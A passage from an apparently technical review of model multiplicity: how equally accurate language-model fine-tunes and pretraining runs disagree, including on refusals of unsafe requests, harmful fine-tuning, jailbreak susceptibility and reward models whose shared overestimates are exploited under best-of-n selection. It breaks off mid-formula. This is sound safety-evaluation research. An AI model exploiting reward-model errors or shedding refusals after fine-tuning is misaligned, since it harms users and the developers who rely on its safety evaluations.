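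D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these seed-dependent failures from failures that the training data makes unavoidable. If the shortcut is the best way to predict the training labels, every good model should learn it. In McCoy and colleagues' results, accuracy on swapped subjects and objects depended heavily on the seed, but all 100 fine-tunes failed on passives, with little variation. A developer who compares several fine-tunes can discover the weakness with swapped subjects and objects because the models disagree, but would miss the weakness with passives because they all fail.

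### Language models that make decisions from tables

Equally accurate models can disagree even when new inputs resemble their training data. Hamman and colleagues tested T0 on held-out rows of the same tables that supplied its training examples. They used the German credit data and five other datasets, and fine-tuned 40 models for each setting, with a tolerance of two percentage points in accuracy. At least two models disagreed on 6% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of training examples.

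More training data did not always reduce the share of conflicting cases. On a car-evaluation dataset, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 512 reduced the share from 19% to 8% and raised accuracy from 81% to 94%. On heart-disease data, the same increase raised the share from 6% to 18%, although accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

To find out why, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial data with two numerical columns, so that they could plot every decision on a plane. Areas where a model should have been confident of one class contained scattered patches where it predicted the other, and these patches moved when the seed changed. A confident answer could therefore come from a patch that most other fine-tunes didn't have.

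The score they compute from a single fine-tune, which they call local stability, is meant to detect such cases. Write x for a row's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), x₁ to xₖ for k random points from a small neighbourhood of x, and f for the probability that the model gives at each point to the answer it chose at x. The score is

S(x, f) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

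Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 at x, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 at four nearby points. The average is 0.775 and the average change is 0.125, so S is 0.65. If all four nearby values were 0.9, S would be 0.9. A low nearby value lowers S both by reducing the average and by increasing the average change.

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They treat the fine-tune F as a random draw from the models that a training procedure could produce, and write f̄(x) for the probability given by the "target" model, which they assume equals the average over those draws. The theorem is

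Pr( f̄(x) ≥ S(x, F) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32), for every ε > ε′,

where ε′ = 2(α + tσ) + O(Lσ²).

The exponential term accounts for chance variation in the sample. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its expectation. The term ε′ accounts for the difference between the fine-tune and the target. The proof assumes that, within the neighbourhood of radius σ, the fine-tune's predictions differ from the target's by at most α on average, and their gradients by at most t on average. It also assumes that both functions are smooth, with a limit L on how sharply they curve.

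The guarantee is very weak at the sample size Hamman and colleagues use. With k = 30 and ε = 0.3, a score of 0.8 implies that the target's probability is at least 0.5, but this implication holds with a guaranteed probability of only 8%. Raising that to 95% would require about 1,065 nearby points. The result also concerns the target model, so individual fine-tunes may still give the opposite answer. Nobody can check in advance whether ε = 0.3 is large enough, because α, t and L are unknown. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not directly computable.

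The experiments support the score better than the theorem does. With 128 training examples, the score's rank correlation with measured pairwise disagreement was at least 0.84 on five of the six datasets. On the car data it was 0.91, compared with 0.26 for the model's confidence alone. Using the score also takes much less time than retraining. For the adult-income data, training 100 fine-tunes took 456 minutes and running them on the test set took another 95, while training one fine-tune and computing the score took about 24 minutes.

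On a larger dataset about hospital readmission, Hamman and colleagues trained only one model, because training 40 would have taken more than five days. Using a cut-off of 0.75 for both confidence and stability, they found that the model was confident but unstable on 20% of test cases. Without the other 39 models, they could not measure how many of those decisions would have changed from one model to another.

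### Do models become more alike with training and size?

One might expect the problem to shrink as models improve. If every model learned the true distribution of text perfectly, they would all compute the same probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues tested how far real models move towards this by measuring the per-token KL divergence between pretraining runs with different seeds. They found four phases:

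| Phase | Approximate training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Hardly changes | Giving nearly equal probability to every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Falls quickly | Learning how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Rises quickly | Beginning to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly, if at all | Getting better at using earlier text |

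The early agreement is therefore on word frequencies. Once the models start using context, each does so differently. The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that they may help stabilise training.

The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they were at the start. The comparison used five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of text, and the largest models had only 410 million weights. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern on a test of grammar. They caution that gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

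van der Wal and colleagues, who trained most of these models, measured agreement on multiple-choice questions and found less sign of convergence. They used Cohen's κ, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between runs with different seeds peaked at a κ of about 0.7 near step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If models chose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Over the same period, each run's answers became steadily more like its final answers, but those final answers differed between runs.

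The two results are compatible. Average divergence over ordinary text may fall because the models agree more on easy, common tokens, while they still disagree on the harder choices in exam questions. This is a guess that neither group tested. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that information about grammar and meaning developed in similar ways across seeds, so the runs were more alike internally than their answers suggest.

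Greater size can also make training less reliable. Of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues analysed, only two had unusual accuracy for their size, and both were 410-million-weight models whose loss had spiked during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning, based on 1,000 runs each of BERT's base and large versions on a paraphrase task. With the noise from the finite test set removed, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. Many of the large fine-tunes would therefore not count as equally good, and a developer could reject the worst by testing them.

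In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by pretraining five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each, then fine-tuning each pretrained model five times per task. Within each size, accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Changing just the fine-tuning seed still changed whether the model was right on 7.2% of items for the smallest size and 8.6% for the largest.

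That increase is more striking after accounting for accuracy. The smallest models were wrong about 26% of the time and the largest about 16%, so two of the smallest could differ in correctness on at most 51% of items, and two of the largest on at most 32%. The rate at which fine-tunes differed was 14% of this maximum for the smallest models and 27% for the largest. Although the larger models made fewer mistakes, a greater proportion of their mistakes depended on the fine-tuning seed.

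Zhong and colleagues found the opposite trend for the pretraining seed, whose contribution to the variance fell from 0.017 for the smallest models to 0.007 for the largest. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that larger models were more alike after pretraining. Across tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining, with a higher ratio for larger models.

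A developer who compares one small model with one large one can easily mistake this noise for an effect of size. In Zhong and colleagues' data, a single BERT-large was better than a single BERT-base on 7% of items and worse on 4.5%, but two copies of BERT-base with different fine-tuning seeds differed on 8%. Zhong and colleagues then averaged over many seeds and subtracted a baseline for chance, which showed that some of the losses were real. The largest models were less reliable than the smallest on at least 4% of items, though they were 10 points more accurate overall.

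Some evidence from pretraining supports the claim that larger models converge, but these fine-tuning experiments don't. Hamman and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of T0, which has billions of weights, still disagreed, but they didn't compare model sizes. The studies that directly compared sizes used models far smaller than current ones. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten pretraining runs of models with 7 billion weights, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. Extrapolating from 410 million weights to a present-day model would be speculative, whether one predicts convergence or not.

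### The inputs that still divide models

The models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied differed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. They converged strongly on tokens that the finished models could predict almost with certainty. For other tokens, predictability mattered little. Models trained from different seeds differed about as much on a token with a surprisal of 1 bit, which means a predicted probability of one half, as on one with a surprisal of 8 bits.

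Equally accurate models also disagree on borderline questions. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, for each of eight MNLI pairs, exactly half of the 100 fine-tunes were right. In one of these pairs, the first sentence mentions more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries at a gathering, and the second gives the number of judges and lawyers as 152. The correct label is "neutral", but a small change in a model could plausibly change its answer. Disagreement on pairs like this is probably less worrying than disagreement about who visited whom.

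The swapped-subject sentences, the gender templates and perhaps the pixelated photographs make models disagree for a different reason. They separate two cues that usually point to the same answer in the training data, so models that relied on different cues give different answers. A person would find many of these inputs easy, and a developer may not notice that the training data let models rely on either cue until someone builds a test for it.

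A model's accuracy on one stress test is of limited use for predicting its accuracy on another. D'Amour and colleagues ran their 100 MNLI fine-tunes on HANS and eleven other stress tests, which covered areas such as negation, spelling errors and numerical reasoning. Accuracy on spelling errors tracked ordinary accuracy to some extent, with rank correlations of about 0.4. But the fine-tunes that did best on HANS were not consistently better at anything else, and the rank correlations between HANS accuracy and accuracy on the other stress tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2.

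## Do models that pass the same tests differ in safety, and which stage of training is responsible?

The experiments so far mostly concern wrong answers about sentences, photographs and tables. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer also needs to know how often it helps with dangerous requests, and whether another fine-tune with the same capability score would help more often. Several groups have measured how this rate varies between fine-tunes, though few checked that the models were equally capable. A smaller number of groups have repeated pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so they can investigate which stage the differences come from.

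### Five seeds and the same harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They trained low-rank adapters for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general instruction-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds, saving the model after each of five epochs (passes through the data). A further experiment, in which Llama learned from its own answers, brought the total to 150 saved models.

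They gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a grader model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in all four combinations. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 fulfilled requests.

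Part of that range is chance, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary randomly (at zero, a model always takes the most probable token). For a score near 0.78 on 440 instructions, this noise has a standard deviation of at most two percentage points. The scores of five identical models would span nine points or more at most about 1% of the time. This was the widest of 20 ranges, one for each combination and epoch, so chance alone isn't entirely ruled out, but the seed very probably contributed.

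Differences this large can reverse a conclusion. Llama's fine-tunes were on average more harmful at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tune might have found the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues did not measure capability, so we can't tell whether their five fine-tunes were equally good. The one that scored 0.73 may have been worse at following instructions. They also describe both base models as instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to have only been pretrained. If they used those versions, some of the increase in harmfulness could come from the models learning to follow instructions for the first time, including harmful ones. When Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness stayed much lower. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the new data affects harmfulness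 more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do. But harmfulness could also have stayed lower because Llama's own answers were poor and taught it little about following instructions.

### Safety measured alongside capability

Members of the same group later took up the missing measurement in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They argue that researchers often choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner would choose the settings that work best for the task. They propose fixing a capability goal first, then comparing safety among models tuned to meet it.

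The researchers took four instruction-tuned models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8k (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions). They tried four adapter settings for each pairing of model and dataset, using a rank of 16 or 64 and correcting either two kinds of attention matrix or all the linear layers. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmark sets and used a judge model, Llama Guard 3, to flag harmful replies.

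Alpaca has no standard accuracy score. For the other four datasets, the table gives the percentage of the most accurate fine-tune's replies that were flagged as harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
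| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data made some models more harmful and others less harmful. Some of these changes are too small to interpret. For example, Qwen-3-8B gave about four more harmful replies out of 1,840 after fine-tuning on GSM8k.

The largest increases, for the two Qwen models after fine-tuning on ARC, are probably misleading. ARC's answers are single letters, and models trained on them began to answer the safety questions the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness scores rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. They think Llama Guard misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety, and they recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score.

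A capability threshold based only on the fine-tuning task wouldn't catch this problem. The Qwen-3-4B fine-tune with a harmfulness rate of 48.7% would have passed, because training on ARC raised its accuracy on that task from 78.2% to 86.9%. The same training made its open-ended answers incoherent.

Capability also matters when researchers compare methods for keeping a model safe. SafeLoRA is a published method that modifies an adapter after training. It estimates which directions in weight space carry the model's safety training by subtracting the weights of an unaligned version from those of the aligned one. It then projects the adapter's changes onto those directions wherever they deviate too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with an ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k:

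| Version | Accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

In the first two rows, SafeLoRA's lower harmfulness comes with a 19-point loss in accuracy, which a comparison on harmfulness alone would miss. SafeLoRA still removes more than half of the harmful replies when accuracy is nearly equal, so most of its benefit here does not depend on losing accuracy. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than the ordinary adapter (69.9% against 74.1%) and had a higher harmfulness rate (6.7% against 3.6%).

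The results also depend on the choice of safety measure. For the Alpaca fine-tunes, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared harmfulness, measured with Llama Guard, with compliance, measured with the SORRY-Bench grader. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to an unsafe request with a harmless answer. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

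Fraser and colleagues found that more epochs made models more harmful or left them unchanged, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. The earlier study measured compliance and the later one mainly harmfulness. This may explain part of the contradiction, but probably not all of it, because the studies also used different training settings and possibly different kinds of base model.

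Even with one judge, the result can depend on the set of questions. After training on GSM8k, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench questions but more harmful on BeaverTails questions.

All this weakens claims that one fine-tuning method is safer than another when those claims rest on a single run of each method, with one judge and no check on capability. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which tests a defence against harmful fine-tuning, includes two independent runs of the same configuration. After the attack, one refused 20% of harmful requests and the other 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so the gap is two replies, but it is about as large as several differences between methods in the same paper. The two runs scored 72 and 81 on the paper's combined safety measure.

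These problems make differences in safety harder to measure, but they aren't evidence that equally capable models are equally safe. Neither of the two larger studies settles whether they are. Fraser and colleagues varied the seed without measuring capability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured capability, but reported the spread across adapter settings and epochs, not seeds.

### How a nested design separates the stages

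Suppose that a group pretrains a model I times with different seeds and fine-tunes each result J times, again with different seeds. Statisticians call this a nested design because every fine-tune belongs to exactly one pretraining run. Write yᵢⱼ for the score of fine-tune j from pretraining run i. The variance of the scores has two parts,

Var(y) = σ²_pre + σ²_fine,

where σ²_fine is the variance among fine-tunes of the same pretraining run and σ²_pre is the variance among the runs' true averages. To estimate them, one first calculates two mean squares, with ȳᵢ as the average for run i and ȳ as the overall average:

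MS_within = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (I(J − 1))

MS_between = J Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (I − 1)

The estimates are then

σ²_fine = MS_within and σ²_pre = (MS_between − MS_within) / J.

The subtraction is necessary because averages over a few fine-tunes would differ by luck even if all the pretraining runs were equivalent.

Suppose three pretraining runs have two fine-tunes each, with harmful-response rates of 4% and 6% for the first run, 9% and 11% for the second, and 14% and 16% for the third. The run averages are 5%, 10% and 15%. MS_within is 2 and MS_between is 50, so σ²_fine is 2 and σ²_pre is (50 − 2)/2 = 24. Pretraining accounts for 24/26 of the variance, or 92%.

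Sampling noise in each test score counts towards σ²_fine and makes fine-tuning look more important than it is. Testing each fine-tune several times adds a third level to the design and separates this noise out. Zhong and colleagues used a version with more levels for single test items. They let c equal 1 if a model answers the item correctly and 0 otherwise, and they divide its expected squared error as follows:

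E[(1 − c)²] = Bias² + PretVar + FineVar + CkptVar.

Bias is the share of all models that get the item wrong, and the other terms are the variances due to the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the epoch at which training stopped. If half of the models are right, the expected error is 0.5, made up of 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance, with the variance divided among the three sources.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) applies the simpler two-level design to seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, and scores each fine-tuned model on how well it generalises. MS_between was 125 times MS_within, so σ²_pre/σ²_fine = (125 − 1)/14 ≈ 8.9. The pretraining seed therefore accounts for 89.9% of the variance.

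That share is uncertain because it is based on only seven pretraining runs. If the seeds were a random sample and the scores roughly normal, the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 98%. The seven seeds also come from several of the paper's tiers, which range from "super" to "bad". Deliberately choosing seeds from both ends would inflate the share.

To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, the same paper pairs the starting weights from each of ten pretraining seeds with the data order from every other seed. A seed's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights performed with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order performed with other starting weights (0.02). A good result seems to depend on the combination, so a developer could not expect to reproduce it by reusing only the starting weights or only the data order.

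*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) applies the same crossed design to BERT's fine-tuning seed and finds that validation performance varies widely between combinations of starting weights and data order. On two small datasets, models trained with the worst choices of both were more likely to fail than to beat guessing.

The pretraining seed can also change capability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly across pretraining seeds, even with the data order fixed, while their perplexity on Wikipedia text was fairly stable. Two pretraining runs with matching losses may therefore not both meet the acceptance threshold, so a study of their safety has to check capability again after fine-tuning.

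### Which stage matters more?

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early nested alignment experiment on reward models, which grade responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

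To see how the reward models behaved in use, the researchers had another model write many candidate answers to a prompt and let each reward model choose the best. This puts the reward models somewhat outside their training distribution, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose quality the reward model overestimates. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same answer.

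| Task | Size of reward model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 64 candidates | 220 million | 59% | 30% |
| | 770 million | 55% | 26% |
| | 3 billion | 43% | 26% |
| Assistant's replies, 32 candidates | 220 million | 55% | 32% |
| | 770 million | 51% | 32% |
| | 3 billion | 47% | 35% |

Random choices would agree less than 4% of the time. Agreement was well above that even between different pretraining runs, but sharing a pretraining run increased it in every row.

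Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared some of each other's overestimates. When the largest reward models were used to choose the best of 64 candidate summaries, the scores they gave rose by 2.21. Scores from other reward models rose 89% as much if they came from the same pretraining run, and 76% as much if they came from a different one. A developer checking one reward model against another would therefore do better to use one from a different pretraining run.

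The reward models may already have disagreed in-distribution. The largest reward models for summaries were right on about 71% of held-out pairs, so two of them could disagree on up to 58%. Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence that the difference grew comes from later in training. As reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point, the reward models' rankings of its summaries became less correlated, especially when those reward models came from different pretraining runs.

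Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the replies from a model trained against all five reward models together were in list format, compared with roughly 8% of the human preference data. Most of the individual reward models also encouraged lists. A developer can't find this kind of flaw by looking for disagreement between models, and the same is true of the passive sentences that all 100 BERT fine-tunes failed on.

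Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They reported that, after correction for sampling noise, refusal rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in post-training seed and at 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how much the base model and the instruction data influence 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". For each bias, they compared a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts containing the misleading element, and scaled the difference from −1 to 1.

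The experiment used two base models that had only been pretrained, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used for each. Fine-tuning each model on both datasets with three seeds produced twelve fine-tuned models. If the instruction data determined their biases, models trained on the same dataset should have had similar biases. If the base model did, models fine-tuned from the same base should have had similar biases whichever dataset they were trained on.

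The fine-tunes grouped more by base model than by data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.104 when grouping by base model, 0.028 by data and 0.014 at random. They saw the same pattern in other people's published full fine-tunes of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

A score of 0.104 still indicates a lot of overlap. The average distance between fine-tunes of different base models was only about 12% greater than between fine-tunes of the same one. The result supports the claim that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but a fine-tune's biases also depend on much else. Seeds contributed somewhat, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The base models also differed in architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment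 can't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.

These results appear to conflict with those of Zhong and colleagues, who found that the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. Zhong and colleagues checked whether individual answers to fairly ordinary test items were right, and a very small change can flip a borderline answer. The fine-tuning seed also sets the starting weights of BERT's classifier, which increases the seed's influence. The studies that found a larger role for pretraining looked mainly at average rates or at behaviour further from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues' gender-shortcut results, which clustered by pretrained checkpoint, fit this explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly.

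The pretraining run may matter less in larger models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, sharing a pretraining run added 29 percentage points of agreement on summaries at 220 million weights but only 17 at 3 billion. On assistant replies, it added 23 points at the smaller size and 12 at the larger. The gap narrowed almost entirely because fine-tunes of the same pretraining run agreed less often, which fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning seed played a larger role in bigger models.

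The largest models for which any of these studies repeated pretraining had three billion weights, and the largest in the study of refusals had one billion. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the current frontier, where a single pretraining run is extremely expensive. Most developers start from one fixed base model, so they would see only the variation that comes from fine-tuning and could underestimate how differently an equally capable model from another pretraining run would behave.

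### Training runs with every seed fixed

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show in *The Butterfly Effect* that fixing every random choice would be a fragile way to avoid the problem. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies and changed the weights of one very slightly. They then trained both copies with the same examples in the same order and compared the results.

Their main measure is the loss barrier, which shows how much worse the training loss becomes on the straight line between two sets of weights, θ and θ′:

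barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ], with α between 0 and 1.

If both networks have a loss of 0.10 and the worst point between them has a loss of 0.50, the barrier is 0.40. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended training in the same low-loss basin.

For a small image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier between copies. The copies had similar accuracy but ended in different basins. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. When Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other, the barriers didn't shrink. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, not just rearranged versions of the same one, although a better matching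 method might still find a correspondence.

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and is usually far more stable, but more pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint produced the largest barriers. They saw signs of the same problem when fine-tuning OLMo, a much larger language model, on school mathematics. They suspect that the longest-trained BERT had overfitted its pretraining data, but they did not test this.

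Runs with the same fixed seeds can still differ, because graphics processors can carry out the same calculation in a slightly different order and round the result differently. These rounding differences resemble the tiny changes in the experiment, and in fine-tuning they may often be too small to move a model into another basin. Kwok and colleagues did not measure harmful behaviour, so how much rounding alone could change a model's refusals remains unknown. Even a barrier of zero would not show that two models refuse the same requests, since networks in the same basin can still give different answers to individual inputs.

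## How can more of the acceptable models be found?

Researchers found the differences described so far by training many models where a developer would normally train one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) divides the methods for finding more acceptable models into enumerating the set, sampling from it, and searching it for models with a chosen property. Enumeration works only for very simple models. With neural networks, researchers retrain, alter an existing model, or look for a model that disagrees with an existing one.

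### Retraining and what clean runs prove

The simplest method is to repeat the training procedure with new seeds, and perhaps new settings, and discard any model that doesn't meet the threshold. The runs can be done in parallel, but each takes as much compute as the first.

Suppose a developer gets n acceptable models this way and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the procedure produces a bad model with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

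(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate of bad models |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Five clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. A procedure that went wrong 45% of the time would still produce five good models in a row about one time in 20. When all n runs are clean and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. If one of 20 models is bad, the bound rises from 14% to about 22%.

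The calculation assumes that the developer's checks catch every bad model. If they catch only half, the bound doubles, and 59 clean runs show only that the rate of bad models is below about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Fine-tunes of one base model share its pretraining, so the bound applies only to further fine-tunes of that base.

Varying the settings as well as the seed explores more of the acceptable set, but it changes what the bound means. If the 59 runs use 59 different learning rates, the bound applies to the average proportion of bad models across those learning rates. It barely limits the proportion at any single learning rate, because one run without a bad model leaves an upper bound of 95%.

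The bound applies only to the training procedure, however many runs there are. An exact search of the whole set of acceptable models can find far more disagreement, as it did for Marx and colleagues' classifiers.

Random sampling would miss unusual models even if it covered the set of acceptable models evenly. Dai and colleagues study the largest possible set for N yes/no decisions. They treat each of the 2ᴺ ways of answering as a separate model and keep those that are accurate enough. They can sample this set uniformly, which nobody can do for a large network, and they can also search it for the model that treats two groups most equally. The random draws were much less fair than the model found by search. Their set may include patterns of answers that no trainable model could produce, so the gap may be a different size for real fine-tunes, but extreme models are probably rare among acceptable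 fine-tunes too.

### Small changes to a trained model

A cheaper approach starts from one finished model and changes its weights slightly, many times over. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network, normally serves to prevent overfitting during training. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, apply it after training instead. They multiply each weight wⱼ by a random number zⱼ,

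w′ⱼ = zⱼ wⱼ,

and keep the resulting model if its loss is within ε of the original's. In the Bernoulli version, zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. In the Gaussian version, zⱼ has a mean of 1 and a variance of α.

If p or α is too large, most of the altered models will be too poor to keep. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, Hsu, Li and colleagues prove that with suitably scaled data

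Pr(w′ is in the set) ≥ 1 − (1 + λ)pM/ε,

where M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. With M = 1, λ = 0 and ε = 0.02, dropping 0.1% of the weights keeps at least 95% of the draws in the set.

Their guarantee for neural networks is much weaker. The limit on the increase in loss contains the factor (mα + 1)ᴷ − 1, where K is the number of layers and m is the width of the widest layer. For 30 layers with a width of 1,000 and α = 0.001, this factor is over a billion. Testing is therefore the only way to know whether an altered deep network is acceptable.

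In tests on six small tables of financial and medical data, using networks with one hidden layer, dropout mostly revealed more disagreement than retraining did at the same loss, and was 29 to 306 times faster per model. Its main limitation, which Hsu, Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the altered models may all lie close to the original. Dropout could therefore reveal less disagreement than retraining in larger networks. They suggest retraining a few times to reach different regions, then applying dropout to each result.

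Dropout makes its changes blindly. Hsu and Calmon instead choose an item x and a possible answer k, and look for the acceptable model that gives this answer the highest probability:

maximise h_w(x)ₖ over w, subject to L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε.

Adversarial weight perturbation starts from a trained model and takes small steps in whichever direction most quickly raises the probability of one possible answer, stopping when the loss reaches the limit. The procedure is repeated for every possible answer and every item. For a single item, a few well-chosen models, no more than the number of possible answers, can provably have the same Rashomon capacity as the whole set.

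In Hsu, Li and colleagues' comparison, weight perturbation, which searches for models with extreme predictions, found more disagreement than sampling models through dropout or retraining. But it needs a separate optimisation for each answer to each item, so 1,000 items with four answers each require 4,000 optimisations. On the four datasets with timings, Gaussian dropout was 1,100 to 5,300 times faster per model. The search can also miss acceptable models that can't be reached from the starting point by steadily increasing the quantity being optimised.

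If weight perturbation flips a model's answer to one dangerous request, an acceptable model with that flaw exists, but ordinary fine-tuning might never produce it.

### DIVERSE

Weight perturbation searches the full space of weights and has to start again for each item. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, search a much smaller space and look for disagreement over a whole dataset at once. They freeze the trained network and insert extra layers that rescale and shift its internal signals. If h is the list of signals at some layer, the inserted layer replaces it with

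γ(z) ⊙ h + β(z), where γ(z) = 1 + tanh(zW_γ) and β(z) = tanh(zW_β).

Here z is a short list of d numbers, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and W_γ and W_β are fixed matrices of random numbers. When z is zero, every γ is 1 and every β is 0, which leaves the original network unchanged. The tanh function keeps γ between 0 and 2 and β between −1 and 1, so no signal can grow out of control. All the inserted layers share the same z, so with d = 2, two numbers control every variation the search can reach.

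Eerlings and colleagues choose z with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that doesn't need gradients. It draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. A search tries 162 models for d = 2 (27 rounds of six candidates) and 640 for d = 8.

Each candidate's score is

F(z) = Div(z) · exp(−Δ(z)² / 2ε²),

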